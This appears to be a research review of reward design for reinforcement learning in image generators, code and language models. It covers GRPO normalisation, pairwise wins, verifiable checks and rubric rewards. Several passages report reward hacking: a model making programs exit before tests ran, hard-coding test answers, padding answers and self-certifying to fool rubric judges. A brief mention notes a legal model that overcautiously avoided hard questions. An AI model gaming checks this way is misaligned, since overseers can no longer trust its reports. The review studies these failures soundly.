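GRPO can also magnify small differences in reward, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get exactly the same advantages as four with rewards of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. If the second four all show the wrong number of cats, a trivial difference in colour can produce a full-sized update.

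*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, in the extreme case where seven of the eight outputs in a group get equal rewards, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 however small its lead. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. Small differences are exaggerated more when a reward model gives all outputs similar scores, as PickScore tends to do on strong generators.

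Normalising rewards by their standard deviation is useful when the differences between them are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this normalisation made little difference when rewards were rare but reliable. With a noisy Bradley–Terry reward model, removing it improved both win rates and the variety of answers.

### Replacing scores with pairwise wins

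In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame much of the reward hacking in image generators on this enlargement of small differences. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 scores, its pictures became badly oversaturated around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward, another model that scores one image at a time, made the pictures unnaturally dark.

Their alternative has a judge compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an image that beats five of the seven others gets 5/7. They tested the results on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. For UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each picture against one to five requirements. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

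| Training reward | UniGenBench, overall | Lettering | Logical reasoning | GenEval, overall | GenEval, counting | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.3 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 62.9 | 71.6 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 33.1 | 31.0 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 6.31 |
| pairwise wins | 69.5 | 47.1 | 44.1 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 6.52 |

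With HPSv2 as the reward, the aesthetic score rose slightly and faithfulness fell, which is the usual trade-off. The nine-point drop in counting is much clearer evidence of harm than the two-point drop on FLUX.2-dev. Using pairwise wins as the reward improved both aesthetics and faithfulness. On lettering, it beat UnifiedReward, the strongest score-based reward, by 12.7 percentage points, although the generator still failed more than half of the lettering checks. A preference signal in a better form, such as pairwise wins, can therefore improve correctness even without a program that checks spelling.

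The change from scores to wins explains only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into wins, the drift towards dark pictures largely stopped, but the overall UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The rest of the rise to 69.5 came with a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly. Wang and colleagues don't give a lettering score for the converted version, so the 12.7-point gain in lettering can't be divided in the same way.

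Their explanation of the benefit also seems incomplete. They argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. A judge that ranks eight images consistently gives them win rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, however trivial the differences between the images. The method does remove the size of the gaps between scores. The top image in such a ranking gets an advantage of about 1.4, whereas a single outlier could get 2.47 with raw scores.

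With win rates, the group's total score also can't be inflated, because one image's win is another's loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with rewards of this kind, GRPO trains each output to beat the others in its group. If the judge prefers dark pictures, the darker ones will still win. When Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the judge's decisions, the overall score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias towards polish would push every update in the same direction.

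## Do verifiable rewards close the gap?

A verifiable reward removes the influence of taste, which remains when a judge compares images in pairs. A program counts the cats in an image, reads the text on a sign or runs tests on code, and an ugly output that passes gets the same reward as a beautiful one. If a quality improves in proportion to its weight in the reward, this training should improve correctness quickly, while polish stays the same or gets worse.

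### Counting objects and reading signs

Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO in May 2025, trained separate copies of SD3.5-Medium on two rewards of this kind. One was for composition. When a prompt asks for a number of objects, an object detector counts them in the picture, and the reward is:

1 − |number generated − number requested| / number requested

A picture with six giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and one with three gets 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, the generator gets part of the reward for drawing the right number of objects and the rest if their colour or position is also right.

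The other reward was for lettering on signs. It used the edit-distance score described earlier, under which BAKERRY instead of BAKERY earns 0.83.

Training on the first reward raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95%, and training on the second raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Text accuracy is an average of partial credit, so a model could score 92% without getting any sign fully right, for example if every sign had 13 characters and one was wrong.

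| GenEval group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with the test prompts removed. Most were of the types the generator was worst at, with seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every colour prompt. The partial credit probably also helped, because it can separate better pictures from worse ones even when none in the group is fully correct.

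More than one algorithm can produce this gain. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TDM-R1*, used a different method to train a fast generator that makes a picture in four steps, raising its GenEval score from 61% to 92%.

As noted earlier, the KL penalty protected image quality in the composition run. It did the same for lettering, as Liu and colleagues' scores on a separate set of general prompts show:

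| Training of SD3.5-Medium | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA image quality | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 22.34 |
| composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 21.16 |
| composition, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 22.37 |
| lettering, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 21.79 |
| lettering, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 22.44 |

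Without the penalty, the pictures became more correct but less attractive, the reverse of the usual gap. The detector-trained Janus-Pro models showed the same pattern, and a generator trained on a mix that included GenEval and text rewards won only 29% of comparisons with its base model. With the penalty, SD3.5-Medium kept nearly all its polish and reached almost the same task scores as without it. The penalty barely lowers the scores here because a picture can have the right number of giraffes without looking very different from what the generator made before.

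### Do the gains carry over to other prompts?

Some verifiable rewards do close the gap. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60 types of object and tested it on 20 others. Its overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 and its position score from 0.26 to 0.84, so it hadn't just memorised where to put particular objects. It also got better at counting five or six objects after training on two to four.

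Scores on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, improved most where the new test resembled the training. The score for left–right and above–below relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and counting rose from 0.593 to 0.675. The texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

Long prompts were a much harder test. Tang and colleagues compared the original FLUX.1-dev with two further-trained versions. One was trained on the GenEval reward and the other on their own spatial reward model, which had learned from pairs of pictures with right and wrong layouts.

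| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Basic relations, short prompts | Basic relations, long prompts | DPG-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.769 | 0.758 | 82.9 |
| GenEval reward | 0.851 | 0.577 | 57.0 |
| learned spatial reward | 0.875 | 0.845 | 85.0 |

The GenEval-trained version improved on short prompts but lost much of its ability to follow long ones. It left out objects such as candles and a tent, and sometimes drew maps or jackets floating in the air. The version trained on the learned reward did not train on GenEval, but its GenEval score still rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

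The two versions trained on different prompts as well as different rewards, so comparing them doesn't show that a learned reward transfers better than a programmed check. GenEval's prompts are short phrases built from templates, while those used by Tang and colleagues describe detailed scenes with many objects. Training only on short phrases does nothing to preserve a generator's skill with long ones.

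Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, provide some evidence that the prompts were the main problem. Their reward also relies on detectors, but it can handle prompts in ordinary language. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a list of constraints, including things that should not appear.
2. Detectors check each object's presence, number, colour, orientation and depth, and a text reader checks any lettering.
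3. A vision-language model receives the positions and results of those checks, reasons about the spatial relation and gives a score.

The count reward is stricter than Flow-GRPO's. It equals e raised to the negative of the counting error, so a picture with four of five requested cats gets 0.37, compared with 0.8 under Flow-GRPO. Text in the picture earns full credit only if it is spelled correctly and is inside the right object.

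FLUX.1-dev scored 83.8 on DPG-Bench before training on this reward and 84.2 after, so detector-based checks don't have to damage performance on longer prompts. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the final reasoning step, so this doesn't prove that the short prompts caused the damage.

Zhou and colleagues also trained SD3.5-Medium on six rewards, using the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations each time. SpatRelBench, their own harder test, covers details such as which way an object faces and where its lettering is.

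| Training reward | GenEval, overall | Counting | Position | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| text recognition | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| general vision-language model | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

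Surprisingly, training on PickScore here raised the generator's GenEval score by 7 points and its counting score by 18. In the run that Fang and colleagues examined, training the same generator on PickScore lowered its GenEval score by 12 points. The difference strengthens the earlier suspicion that the choice of training prompts strongly affects what a model learns from a preference reward. But PickScore barely improved position, while the spatial reward made it almost perfect. For counting, UnifiedReward did slightly better than the detectors.

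The spatial reward's lead on SpatRelBench is less convincing than its lead on GenEval, because specialised models like those in the reward also grade SpatRelBench. The reward also isn't an exact check. On 500 pictures that people had labelled as spatially right or wrong, it matched the labels on 79%, compared with 72% for UnifiedReward.

Little changed outside spatial relations. SD3.5-Medium's score on WISE, which tests world knowledge, rose from 0.45 to 0.46, and its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.23.

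### When the checker falls behind

A verifiable reward is only as good as its checker, and GenEval's matches human judgement less closely on newer image generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures that eight generators made from the original benchmark's prompts. The checker scored the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, at 44.8%, and people scored it at 42.5%. The checker gave FLUX.1-dev 62.9% and people gave it 73.1%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the checker's score was 75.4% and people's was 93.1%.

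The checker now underrates good generators because it learned to recognise objects from ordinary photographs and applies rigid geometric rules. If a suitcase is under a table, the boxes drawn around the two objects overlap, and the checker is likely to mark a correct picture wrong. In the *EPIC* audit, GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it doesn't show how many wrong pictures GenEval passed.

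These errors affect training as well as measurement. A generator trained with this checker gets more reward for well-separated, easily detected objects, even when an overlapping arrangement would be just as correct. Part of Flow-GRPO's rise from 63% to 95% may therefore come from pictures whose objects are easier to detect. The floating jackets are consistent with this, though Kamath and colleagues didn't include a Flow-GRPO model in their human study.

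They also found that most of the gap on these simple prompts can close without reinforcement learning. When a language model added detail to the prompts, human judges' score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 73.1% to 95.3%.

Their replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). People judged that the best generator, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would be fully correct, which is close to the observed figure. Counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" were the weakest areas. A model trained with a reward until it almost always gets "four giraffes" right will therefore still make many errors when the giraffes must also be striped, made of glass and behind a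 sheep.

### Tests for code and answers for mathematics

Programming and mathematics problems are better suited to this kind of training because the checks are often precise and easy to run. A program runs the tests or compares the final answer with the known one, so nobody has to read the model's attempts.

The best-known demonstration in mathematics is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format. The company avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. No preference-trained model in the studies discussed so far gained nearly as much in correctness.

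Test results can also train a model that chooses between programs. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that rates a program one function at a time. To label an unfinished program, they had a model complete it several times and recorded the share of completions that were correct. These labels are noisy, so they adjusted them until a scorer trained on them also accurately predicted which finished programs passed the tests.

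OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote eight programs for each of 131 recent contest problems, and the scorer picked one without running any tests. This raised the success rate from 77.1% to 80.9%, or about five more problems. A simpler scorer that rated only whole programs reached 79.4%, so scoring each function separately accounts for perhaps two of the five. The gain is small, but the easy problems were already solved.

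These checks also miss some errors. Zhang and colleagues note that faulty reasoning in mathematics sometimes leads to a correct final answer, and a reward for the answer alone then reinforces the faulty reasoning. Proof checkers avoid this by verifying every step, but someone must first state the problem in a formal language.

Tests for code have a more serious weakness, because a program can pass them without solving the task. Suppose a function should sort any list, and the tests contain three lists. A program that stores the three sorted answers gets full marks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder trick that a model learned during training at OpenAI. It made the program exit before all the tests had run, which the system recorded as a success. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming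 experiment required only the two simplest tests, so it allowed similar shortcuts.

More tests make such shortcuts harder, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests accompanying a change to an open-source project were often written to validate that particular change. A different solution may work and still fail them. Training on such tests would teach a model to guess how the original programmer implemented the change.

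### Checking claims in dialogue

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a test suite is a system that checks claims against sources. It splits an answer into statements and searches for evidence on each one. The reward is the share of statements that the evidence supports.

However, a model can raise the share of supported claims by saying less. A short biography with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores 16/20, or 0.8. If the model keeps only its five highest-confidence claims and all five are supported, the score rises to 1.0, but the reader loses 11 supported claims.

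Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, proposed a measure that also counts how much an answer contains:

precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here K is the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. With K = 20, the full biography scores 0.8 and the cautious one 0.4. But choosing K requires a judgement about what the reader wants, which a checker can't make. If K is too high, the model raises its score by padding its answers with trivial facts.

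*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem during training. When an automatic factuality score was the only reward, answers became less detailed or less relevant. The researchers then rewarded factual precision, detail and relevance together. Averaged over six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points while answers became 23% more detailed. So the trade-off is avoidable, but only because the researchers noticed that the reward left out detail and relevance and added them.

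Refusing to answer raises a similar problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a refusal scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 3, it should refuse unless it is at least 75% sure. A lawyer might want that threshold, while someone planning a pub quiz might want a lower one. Training can also make a model too cautious, as with the legal model in *Better Call Reward* that seemed to avoid difficult questions.

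Even a perfect fact-checker would assess only part of what makes an answer good. An explanation of the fall of the Roman Republic could have every date right and still be poor, and there is no reference answer to compare it with.

### The gap in reverse

R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. Its reward had no term for readability. When DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in one language, the text became easier to read and performance fell slightly. This is the opposite of what happens when a preference-trained model's answers become tidier but no more accurate, and it supports the idea that which quality lags depends on what the reward includes.

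Code that passes automated tests can have a similar problem. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI agents' solutions from SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects, and automated tests check the fixes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

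The study was fairly small. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives rejection rates between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

Poor polish explains only some of the rejections. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of METR's findings, lists poor code quality among the reasons, but also changes that broke other code and changes that failed at their main job. The last two are correctness failures that the tests missed. Qualities that the check leaves out therefore lag under a verifiable reward, and these can include other kinds of correctness.

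METR compared finished agents, so its results can't show that training on tests caused the problem. Models trained in some other way might have written code that maintainers liked even less. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the much broader claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's data provide some support for this, since the maintainers' verdicts seem to have improved more slowly than the test scores, though the daily.dev summary describes this as one of the weaker findings.

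METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had only a single attempt. A human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the work. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of comments.

The image experiments also suggest that the divide need not grow. With a KL penalty, SD3.5-Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, while its PickScore on general prompts stayed level and its ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03. PickScore and ImageReward are imperfect measures of human taste, but both should have fallen if training on a checkable task always made everything else worse.

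## Do checklists and rubrics close the gap?

An object detector can count the giraffes in a picture, but no simple program can tell whether the picture looks like a storybook illustration or whether a reply to a medical question is safe to follow. A decomposed reward is meant to check such things automatically. A model answers many small yes-or-no questions about the output, and the reward is the share answered yes. Researchers tend to call the list of questions a checklist for pictures and a rubric for text.

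### One prompt, question by question

Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, give the example "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". They turn it into a small graph of objects, attributes and relations, which yields seven questions:

1. Are there bicycles?
2. Are there four of them?
3. Are they white?
4. Are there cows?
5. Are there three of them?
6. Are they plastic?
7. Are the bicycles in front of the cows?

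A picture that is right except for a missing cow gets 6/7, or 0.86, and the failed question shows what went wrong.

Now suppose the picture shows four white bicycles in front of three plastic chairs. Question 4 fails, but a judge that takes the other questions one at a time may still answer yes to "three", "plastic" and "in front". The picture then also gets 0.86, although it contains no cows. Ban, Xie and colleagues prevent this by recording which questions depend on which. Questions 5, 6 and 7 make sense only if there are cows, so they fail along with question 4, and the score drops to 3/7, or 0.43.

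Ban, Xie and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on PickScore and a checklist together, with and without the rule. The generator trained without the rule won only 45.8% of comparisons against the one trained with it. A fixed list of 15 general questions, such as whether the "key objects" were present, did about as badly, at 46.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on questions written for the particular prompt and linked in the right order.

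### How often is the judge wrong?

Qwen3.5-27B, the judge that Ban, Xie and colleagues used in training, matched a person's answers 91.9% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash matched 93.0%. These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the person answered yes to 70% of the questions. When the person answered no, the two judges agreed only 81–85% of the time, so they passed roughly one in six failed requirements. Qwen3-VL-32B, a weaker judge, passed about half of the failed requirements, though its overall accuracy was only around five points lower. The test also used only one annotator and pictures from one generator.

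Wrongly answering yes to a checklist question usually harms training more than wrongly answering no, according to research cited in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). A policy can learn to produce more of whatever gets the incorrect yes. The paper therefore recommends objective questions that each cover one thing.

The choice of questions also adds noise. Replacing the model that wrote the questions hardly changed the average ranking of commercial image generators, but for individual prompts, scores from the two sets of questions had an average correlation of only 0.67. GRPO compares images made for the same prompt, so a single training update is less reliable than the stable ranking suggests.

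### Separate credit for each requirement

Yu and Lu compared PickScore with the GenEval 2 checklist on 307,772 images from four strong open generators. They scored GenEval 2 by the probability a judge model gives to the right answer to each question. PickScore barely varied. Its average for each generator was between 0.887 and 0.907, and its standard deviation was less than 5% of the average, compared with 18–23% for GenEval 2.

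GRPO can still learn from a narrow range of scores because it enlarges small differences. The more serious problem is that these differences had little to do with correctness. When Yu and Lu compared two pictures made for the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 scored the same one higher only 52.5–56.7% of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 50% by chance. These figures may understate how well PickScore detects clear mistakes, since some pairs probably contained two correct pictures that differed only slightly in the judge's confidence.

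They then trained FLUX.2-dev and a second generator, Qwen-Image-2512, with CAST, which applies GRPO's advantage formula to each question separately. Suppose one picture has the right numbers of bicycles and cows but puts the bicycles behind, while another puts them in front but is one cow short. Both get 6/7, so the generator can't learn from a summed reward what to copy from each.

With yes-or-no scores, if only one picture in a group of 16 has three cows, its advantage on the cow-counting question is √15, or about 3.9. On a question that half the pictures pass, the advantage for passing is only 1. Crediting each question separately therefore gives extra weight to rare successes, which an ordinary reward is slow to reinforce.

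CAST also estimates which part of the picture each question concerns, using the judge model's attention to the image as it processes the relevant words of the prompt, so credit for the cows goes mostly to the area around them. All the reinforcement learning runs used 128 prompts with 16 images each and concentrated on the early steps of generation, when the layout takes shape.

| Training of FLUX.2-dev | GenEval 2 | Counting | Position | Overall quality (Qwen-Image-Bench) |
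|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| aesthetic predictor | 81.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 53.3 |
| summed checklist | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 52.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 53.4 |

Yu and Lu describe the second row as a preference reward, but the reward was LAION's aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt. The row therefore shows the effect of rewarding beauty alone, and the two-point fall in counting mentioned earlier comes from this run. On Qwen-Image-2512, the same reward barely changed the GenEval 2 score, which went from 78.0 before training to 77.9. The summed checklist raised it to 79.6, and CAST raised it to 80.8.

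Separate credit accounts for only part of the improvement. FLUX.2-dev scored 86.0 with both separate credit and the right attention maps, 85.1 with separate credit but no maps, and 85.0 when each question was matched to the wrong map.

The main doubt about these results is that the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored the pictures in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from pictures that it wrongly scores highly. It is a smaller model related to the judge that passed half the failed requirements in Ban, Xie and colleagues' study, though GenEval 2 has simpler questions and a different scoring method. The small rise in overall quality suggests that the pictures didn't get worse, but an independent judge would have to confirm that they became more faithful.

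### A more independent test on images

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing its generators on GenEval, which scores images with an object detector. During training, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote several sets of criteria for each prompt, chose the ten most important criteria, and marked each image pass or fail on every one. The criteria included object counts, lettering, spatial relations and visual quality.

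The researchers trained four generators this way and compared them with versions trained on other rewards, including HPSv2. Two of the generators were built on the small language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5.

| Generator | GenEval: before | HPSv2 | Rubric | Counting: before | HPSv2 | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 76.2 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 45.6 | 51.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 52.4 | 55.6 | 60.1 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 24.7 |
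| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 79.4 | 90.9 | 71.3 | 65.0 | 85.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.7 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 84.4 |

On the two strongest generators, Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, training with HPSv2 lowered counting scores by about six points, while training with the rubric raised them by 14 and 9 points respectively. This is good evidence that a decomposed reward can train generators to meet requirements that a preference reward misses. GenEval misjudges many pictures from strong generators, but those errors would explain the difference only if they systematically favoured the rubric-trained versions.

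The rubric's advantage was much smaller on the longer prompts of DPG-Bench. The rubric raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 64.0 to 67.7, while HPSv2 raised it to 66.7. For each of the four generators, HPSv2's gain was about two-thirds to three-quarters of the rubric's.

Counting didn't improve at all on the smallest generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, o4-mini, which miscounts overlapping zebras and tangled bicycles, especially in poor pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because counting accuracy rose from 25.0% to 37.5% when the same judge scored eight candidates from the untrained generator and kept the top four. Selection may have helped where training didn't because a rubric for a GenEval counting prompt has to include the number of objects, while many of the longer training prompts may give the judge less to count.

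Ten annotators checked 1,000 of the criteria. They found that 98.1% fitted the prompt, fewer than 1% contained an invented requirement, and o4-mini's verdicts matched their own 94.8% of the time. This check would catch incorrect criteria but would not show whether any had been left out.

### Rubrics for written answers

In text, missing questions turn out to matter more. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. In the simplest version of the reward, a judge marks each criterion as met or not:

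reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their example questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly to the patient's details but recommends the full 780 earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, because it meets an essential criterion worth 1.0 and an important one worth 0.7.

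A safe answer would score far higher. But if every answer in a GRPO group recommends the full dose, training will reinforce the ones that set out the dangerous calculation most completely. One criterion requires both the working and the reduced dose, but the judge may also give credit for the working alone, which would raise the score to 0.45.

In the best version of the reward, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10, instead of giving separate verdicts that were added up. Compared with ratings from a judge without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, and accuracy by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, and the baseline was a language model's rating, not a reward model trained on human votes.

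Much of the medical gain came from access to a good answer, which can supply facts that a rubric's author doesn't know. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's ratings alone and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Training with rubrics written from reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, but with rubrics written without them it reached only 32.0%.

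GPQA-Diamond gives the clearer evidence about correctness, because its questions have known answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the test, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning behind a correct answer.

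### When the judge accepts too much

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a lenient judge matters. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

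The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

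The panel could be wrong too, but a fixed bias wouldn't make one judge's scores rise while another's fall. As Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that is always too generous by the same amount raises all its scores equally.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them.
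- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.
- In 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic, and the judge accepted that in place of the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. Better judges therefore reduce all three kinds about equally, while splitting compound criteria would address only one.

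### When the list leaves something out

Even an accurate judge can only apply the rubric it has. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Three language models judged factual correctness, so those scores are less certain than a check against sources would be, but all three gave lower scores after training.

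What the rubrics scored probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being true or on leaving something out. It is fairly easy to list what a good medical answer should mention, but nobody can list every false statement an answer might contain. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and it usually loses few points if some of that material is wrong.

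A policy can also learn to look as if it meets a criterion. For example, a standard disclaimer may satisfy a question about safety without making the advice safer. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models misled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of weakness self-certification and lists it, along with verbosity and sycophancy, among the biases that a judge introduces into the reward. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself.

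### Counting what shouldn't be there

Some remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, while Yang and colleagues leave out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the list varies during training. Neither method directly checks statements that no criterion covers.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add such a check. They divide an answer into sentences and have a judge decide whether each one is factually correct and whether it helps to meet the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it, so repetition earns no extra credit. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines precision with rubric coverage, using the formula that Wei and colleagues applied to precision and recall in long factual answers.

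Suppose one answer covers 80% of the rubric but only 40% of its sentences are necessary and correct, while another scores 70% on both measures. A reward for coverage alone scores the padded answer higher, at 0.80 to 0.70, but the combined reward scores it lower, at 0.53 to 0.70. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) starts instead with a reward for staying faithful to the sources and adds a rubric of what a full answer should contain.

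Ryu and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training, judged the answers to medical questions.

| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Sentences necessary and correct | Win rate over starting model | Length compared with starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0× |
| coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8× |
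| coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5× |
| a model judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5× |
| coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5× |

Under the two general criteria, the judge checked whether every part of the answer was necessary and every claim correct. These criteria made almost no difference, perhaps because the policy could fail both and still earn the reward for everything else. In the combined formula, low precision lowers the whole reward no matter how much the answer covers.

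The fourth row is the closest to a preference reward. It did almost as well as the combined reward on win rate, and slightly better on HealthBench when the researchers changed the final judge's instructions. The combined reward had a clearer advantage in how much of the rubric it covered. But the preferences in the fourth row were unusually careful, because they came from a model told to consider coverage, necessity and factual correctness each time. Hurried human voters would probably provide a weaker signal.

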